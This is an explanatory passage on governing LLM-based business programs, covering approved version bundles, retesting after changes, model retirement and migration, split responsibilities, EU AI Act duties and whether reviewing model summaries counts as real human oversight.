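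Once the robot is working, the record of each run should include both pictures, their age, the depth readings, the chosen position and the result of every movement. The shop can then track how often the two cameras disagree, depth is missing or the arm meets too much force. A dirty lens or a shifted camera may raise the first two rates before the robot packs a wrong vase. All three rates may stay the same if the pointing model starts to confuse two products, so an employee should also open a random sample of boxes and compare each vase with the order.

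## Approving changes and assigning responsibility

An approval covers a program as it stands on one day, but the shop and its suppliers keep changing the program afterwards. The shop may raise the $200 limit or rerun an optimiser, and a provider may retire a model. Whoever decides whether an old approval still holds needs an exact record of what it covered.

### The approved bundle

The record should cover everything that can change what the program does, including the parts outside its code:

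| Part | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Code | The exact version of the program and of every library it uses |
| Graph | Nodes, edges and the steps where a person approves something |
| Prompts | A checksum of each call's prompt file |
| Models | Version, settings, hosting platform and retirement date for every call, including any model that checks or grades the others |
| Tool permissions | What each account can do, the $200 limit and the $5,000 daily cap |
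| Monitor rules | The rules, alarm thresholds and share of cases that staff review |
| Evidence | Test cases, results, the approver's name and the date the approval expires |

At startup, the program can check all its files, not only the prompts, against the approved checksums and block payments if any differ. It should also record the bundle's number in every trace so that staff can tell which version made a wrongful payment. Checksums can't cover settings stored elsewhere, so somebody also has to check those. For example, the limit on refunds from the program's account, whether $200 or $20,000, may be set on the payment service's website.

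The model version is the least certain entry because it names software that runs on another company's servers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual experiment in which a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain one failure.

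### Which checks to repeat

Repeating every test after every edit would be safe, but a team that has to do so may start to skip them all. The nature of the change determines which results are out of date:

| Change | Repeat | Usually still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Edited branch | Tests with fixed replies, graph checks, end-to-end tests | Error rates of the model calls |
| Recompiled prompts | Reading the prompts, labelled cases for each changed call, end-to-end tests | Graph checks |
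| New model version | Format tests, labelled cases, end-to-end tests, monitor thresholds | Graph checks |
| Wider tool permission | Ranking of calls, tracing of untrusted data, search for unapproved actions, spending limits | Error rates of calls that the permission doesn't affect |
| Function that the program rewrote | Everything for an edited branch and, if the function calls a model, everything for a recompiled prompt | Results for functions that don't use it |
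| Monitor rule | Replay of recorded runs, counting missed errors and false alarms | Tests of the program itself |

The last column has exceptions. For example, code that shrinks photographs before call 2 changes the model's input, so the shop has to measure call 2's error rate again.

A change can also make each error more expensive without changing any error rate. If the shop raises the limit for automatic refunds from $200 to $500, a 2% rate of wrongful approvals could cost up to $4,000 a day on average instead of $1,600. The approver should then reconsider whether 2% is acceptable.

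Changes that only remove a permission or lower a limit can go live at once and be reviewed afterwards. In an emergency, staff should be able to switch off automatic refunds without waiting for approval.

### Programs that rewrite their own functions

Some programs let a model rewrite a function that has failed, and Qi and colleagues would install the new version once it passes the tests. They contrast this with an agent that writes itself lessons as text and reinterprets them on every run. Code is better for a reviewer because it stays the same until the next rewrite.

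The tests may still miss a fault. Suppose a function finds the order number in an email and fails on a new email format. The model's replacement passes all 40 tests but takes the last order number in the email instead of the first. A customer who replies above an old conversation could get a refund for the wrong order.

It is safest to let the program propose a rewrite but not install it. The proposal goes through the automatic checks, a person compares the two versions, and the shop approves a new bundle. The program's account must not be able to edit the live code, the tests, the spending limits or the monitor rules. Xavier and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their checks protect against an attacker who can edit a workflow's files, but not one who can also edit the checking tool or the system that runs it.

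If a program proposes 20 rewrites a day, nobody will read them carefully for long. The shop could then allow automatic rewrites only in a sandbox, for functions whose results can't affect a payment or a reply to a customer.

### When a provider retires a model

A company can keep using an old software library for years, but it loses access to a hosted model when the provider retires it. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, 2027, exactly 60 days later. Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock set their own retirement dates for the Claude services they operate, so the bundle has to record the platform as well as the model.

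OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. But it has scheduled only three months for GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. A thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum includes a complaint that this is less than the required notice. A shop should plan around the published date, not the general promise.

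Many teams replace a model or service only after it has been shut down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined 3,933 changes to public GitHub projects that mentioned a discontinued model or service. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the replacements after the shutdown date. Reviewers judged only 40% of the late changes in a sample to be repairs to a failing program, and most of the rest to be planned changes or tidying up.

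Longer notice seems to help developers make replacements on time. With 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of replacements for Anthropic's models were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. However, replacing that service required a substantial rewrite, which may have encouraged planning, and 97% of replacements for one OpenAI vision model were late despite six months' notice.

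The most worrying cases were the 14 of 180 genuine replacements in which the program had hidden the error from its users. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the refund program treated an error from call 2 as "not damaged", it would refuse every customer until somebody noticed. The tests with fixed replies should therefore include the provider's error for a retired model and check that the program sends the case to staff.

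Kim also found that 94% of the replacements required edits to source code, and 26% changed the model's name in three or more files. Keeping the name in one settings file makes the change easier, but somebody still has to watch the retirement dates to make it on time. OpenAI's list of models includes a `shutdown_date` that a program can check daily, and Anthropic's usage report shows which models each account key has called. Email notices are less reliable, since several developers in Kim's data learned of a retirement only when their requests failed.

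### How behaviour changes between versions

A newer model usually scores better on average but can still be worse on particular cases. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, sent 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on instruction-following tasks rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the tasks became reliably worse. They chose benchmarks where the models were often inconsistent, so an organization with an easier task should expect fewer such declines.

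The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the same score by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 when the marking ignored small differences in format. Code that accepts only "damaged" is strict in the same way. If a new model answered "**Damaged**" in bold, every approval would go to staff, even if the model's judgement were as good as before.

A shop that changes the model in its monitor has to test the monitor again, even if the refund program hasn't changed, because a new model can judge differently with the same prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) reports this effect in models that grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini and the prompt stayed the same, exact agreement with human grades on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. With a different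 grading method, the same upgrade raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%.

After a model update, the shop has to run all its test cases, because it can't reliably predict which ones will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that predicts which cases the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, and found none that works for every update.

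### Replacing the model behind call 2

Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the vision model behind call 2 in 60 days. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, a company that answers customers' questions for other businesses describes how it handled a similar replacement. It first rejected two models that couldn't reliably produce the required format, then compared the rest with the old model on correctness, refusals to answer, speed and style. Rewriting the prompt for one of the new models brought no clear general improvement, so starting with the old prompt is reasonable.

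The shop can follow a similar schedule:

| Days after the notice | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | Find every program that uses the model, choose a replacement and test its format |
| 8–24 | Run both models on recorded cases and correct any problems |
| 25–34 | Give the new model 5% of live requests |
| 35–59 | Give it all requests, with the old model ready to return |
| 60 | The old model stops working |

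The format test may fail before the model judges any photographs. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that set a non-default `temperature`, which controls how much answers vary, and the latest version of Anthropic's interface has removed the setting. If call 2 sets `temperature`, changing only the model's name will cause an error.

For the comparison, the shop uses 1,000 labelled cases from its original tests. It should run the old model again, because after day 60 nobody can. The invented results below also include a second set of 1,000 cases, explained after the table:

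| Result in 1,000 cases | Old model | New model, old prompt | New model, revised prompt, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Damaged" for an undamaged item | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| "Not damaged" for a damaged item | 9 | 24 | 11 |
| "Unclear" | 60 | 85 | 82 |
| Any other answer | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With the old prompt, the new model makes eight wrongful approvals in 1,000, compared with the old model's ten. It corrects seven of those ten but adds five new ones. This difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the new model is better. But the upper limit on its wrongful approval rate is 1.4%, within the 2% that the contract allows. Staff should still look at the five new errors, because if all five involve screenshots, dishonest customers could exploit the weakness.

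The new model fails on wrongful refusals, with a rate of 2.4%. Staff read the 24 cases and find that most involve teapots with a missing lid. The old model had treated a missing part as damage, although the prompt never mentioned missing parts. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a similar change, quoting OpenAI's warning that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more closely and inferred fewer unstated rules than earlier models. The shop adds the sentence "Count missing parts as damage" to the prompt.

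It can't test that sentence fairly on the cases that prompted it, so employees label 1,000 recent requests. At three minutes each, this takes 50 hours, so it helps to start early. The revised prompt passes on these cases, with upper limits of 1.6% for wrongful approvals and 1.8% for wrongful refusals. "Unclear" answers stay below their 10% limit, but staff will receive about 33 such cases a day instead of 24.

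A reviewer who runs each case only once can mistake random variation for a change. Xu and Wu cite an earlier experiment with small open models in which one run per question missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of unchanged questions. When a case's verdict changes, the shop can run that case ten more times. This will remove many false alarms but won't find the changes that the first run missed.

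During the limited release, the new model handles 20 requests a day. The program should assign requests by order number so a customer who tries again gets the same model. A separate cap of $500 a day limits the damage from a serious failure. Employees check all 200 verdicts from the ten days, and the shop decides beforehand to stop the release if they find six or more wrongful approvals. If the true rate of wrongful approvals is 1%, this rule will stop the release less than 2% of the time. If the rate is 5%, it will do so about 94% of the time. At 2.5%, which is still above the contract's limit, it will do so only about 38% of the time, so the limited release can't replace the larger test.

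Going back means restoring the whole old bundle, because the sentence about missing parts belongs to the new model's prompt and nobody has tested it with the old model. After day 60 the old bundle no longer works, so the shop needs another fallback. It could send every claim to staff, which would take 20 hours of work a day at three minutes each, or keep a second provider's model that has passed the same tests.

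It is also easy to forget to check whether the replacement is the model that the shop already uses to double-check call 2. If it is, the program now calls the same model twice, and the second answer is a much weaker check on the first.

### Who is responsible for what

Suppose wrongful refunds triple on a Tuesday. Three organisations may each hold part of the explanation:

| | Software developer | Model provider | Shop |
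|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Code, graph and prompts | The model, its servers and its retirement date | Approval, permissions, staff and the stop switch |
| Can see | Test results, and any traces the shop shares | Requests and answers, and changes to its own servers | Full traces, payments and complaints |
| Can't normally see | Whether a refund was justified | What the program did with an answer | Why the model's behaviour changed |
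| Should do | Test changes and report faults | Announce changes and answer questions about failures | Approve each bundle, monitor it and compensate customers |

The shop can see that refunds rose and the developer can confirm that the bundle hasn't changed, but only the provider knows whether it altered its servers. The contracts should set how quickly each party must answer questions about changes to its part of the system. They should also specify who may read the traces, since these contain customers' emails and photographs. A developer can often find a fault from the verdicts, times and bundle number, without seeing customers' names.

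Each duty within the shop needs a person responsible for it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It looks for a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a condition that triggers intervention, and a way to escalate problems. For the refund program, the reviewer could be one manager who must stop automatic refunds if the weekly sample contains more than a set number of wrongful approvals, with a deputy to cover holidays.

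### What the EU AI Act requires

For some programs, these duties will be legal requirements. The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the main high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

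The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Refunds for broken vases aren't among them. The refund program also doesn't appear to be a safety component of a product, because under the amendment that term excludes systems intended only for purposes such as service efficiency, automation or convenience. So the program is probably not high-risk, though consumer and personal data laws still apply.

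A hybrid program that screens job applications would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Suppose a software company sells one in which call 1 extracts each applicant's work history, call 2 judges whether the applicant meets each of five requirements, and code rejects anyone who meets fewer than four. Under the Act, the software company is the "provider" and the employer that uses the program is the "deployer". The company that supplies the language model is a separate party with its own obligations.

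The European Commission's *Article 12*, part of an official copy of the amended Act, requires the program to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The fuller text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* adds that the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications. Recording the bundle number with every rejection would help with both.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the hiring program, a recruiter would need a way to reverse a rejection, and the stop control should leave applications waiting instead of rejecting them.

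The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the software company and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the software company hosts the program, the employer may control very few of the logs, so it should agree on access to the rest before signing the contract.

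The Act requires a new assessment for a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that an employer that makes such a change can also take on the provider's duties. If the software company had planned for model replacements, with fixed tests and limits, replacing call 2's model would probably not count. Using the program to decide which current employees to dismiss would be much more likely to count, because its purpose was to screen applicants. Rewritten prompts fall somewhere between these cases. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

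Whether code or a model chooses the steps makes little difference to a system's classification. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists "complex or agentic systems" among the topics in the Commission's May 2026 draft, but the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. A fixed workflow that rejects applicants is therefore as likely to be high-risk as a model-run agent that does the same job. Fixed steps mainly make it easier to show what the program does.

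### Is approving a model's summary real oversight?

To save time, the employer might have a recruiter read a model-written summary, such as "The applicant has no forklift licence," before confirming each rejection. People disagree about whether this counts as oversight.

If a recruiter sees only the model's summary of each application, the decision can depend only on that summary. Two applicants with the same summary look identical, even if one has a licence that the model overlooked because the CV calls it a "counterbalance truck certificate". Even a careful recruiter can't detect this mistake from what is on the screen. The program would still pass a graph check, which shows only that it has a human step.

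Defenders can reply that the recruiter is still useful. A person may notice that the summary gives a bad reason, such as a lack of forklift experience when the job doesn't involve forklifts, and may refuse to reject anyone for it. Someone with authority is also answerable for the decision and can stop the program when the rejections start to look strange. Reading every CV in full takes far longer than reading summaries, and tired people miss things in original documents too.

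Both arguments are sound, but they concern different errors. A reviewer working from a summary can catch a bad decision based on correct facts, but will miss wrong facts unless they look implausible or the reviewer has another source. The reviewer in IAPP's description could be a named person with authority and an escalation route and still see only summaries. Article 14 requires more, since the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly and detect unexpected performance. It is hard to see how a recruiter could do that without access to the CV.

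The approval screen can make the original evidence quick to check. For each requirement, code could show the passage of the CV that the model relied on, with the full CV beside it in case the model missed something. For expensive refunds, `staff_review` should show the photograph, the email and the order record, and reveal the model's verdict only after the employee has made their own decision.

The employer can test this step by planting errors in some of the summaries, as the shop can test its own reviewers with planted cases. If recruiters confirm 48 of 50 rejections based on those summaries, the step catches almost none of the model's misreadings, and the employer should stop counting it as a safeguard against them.
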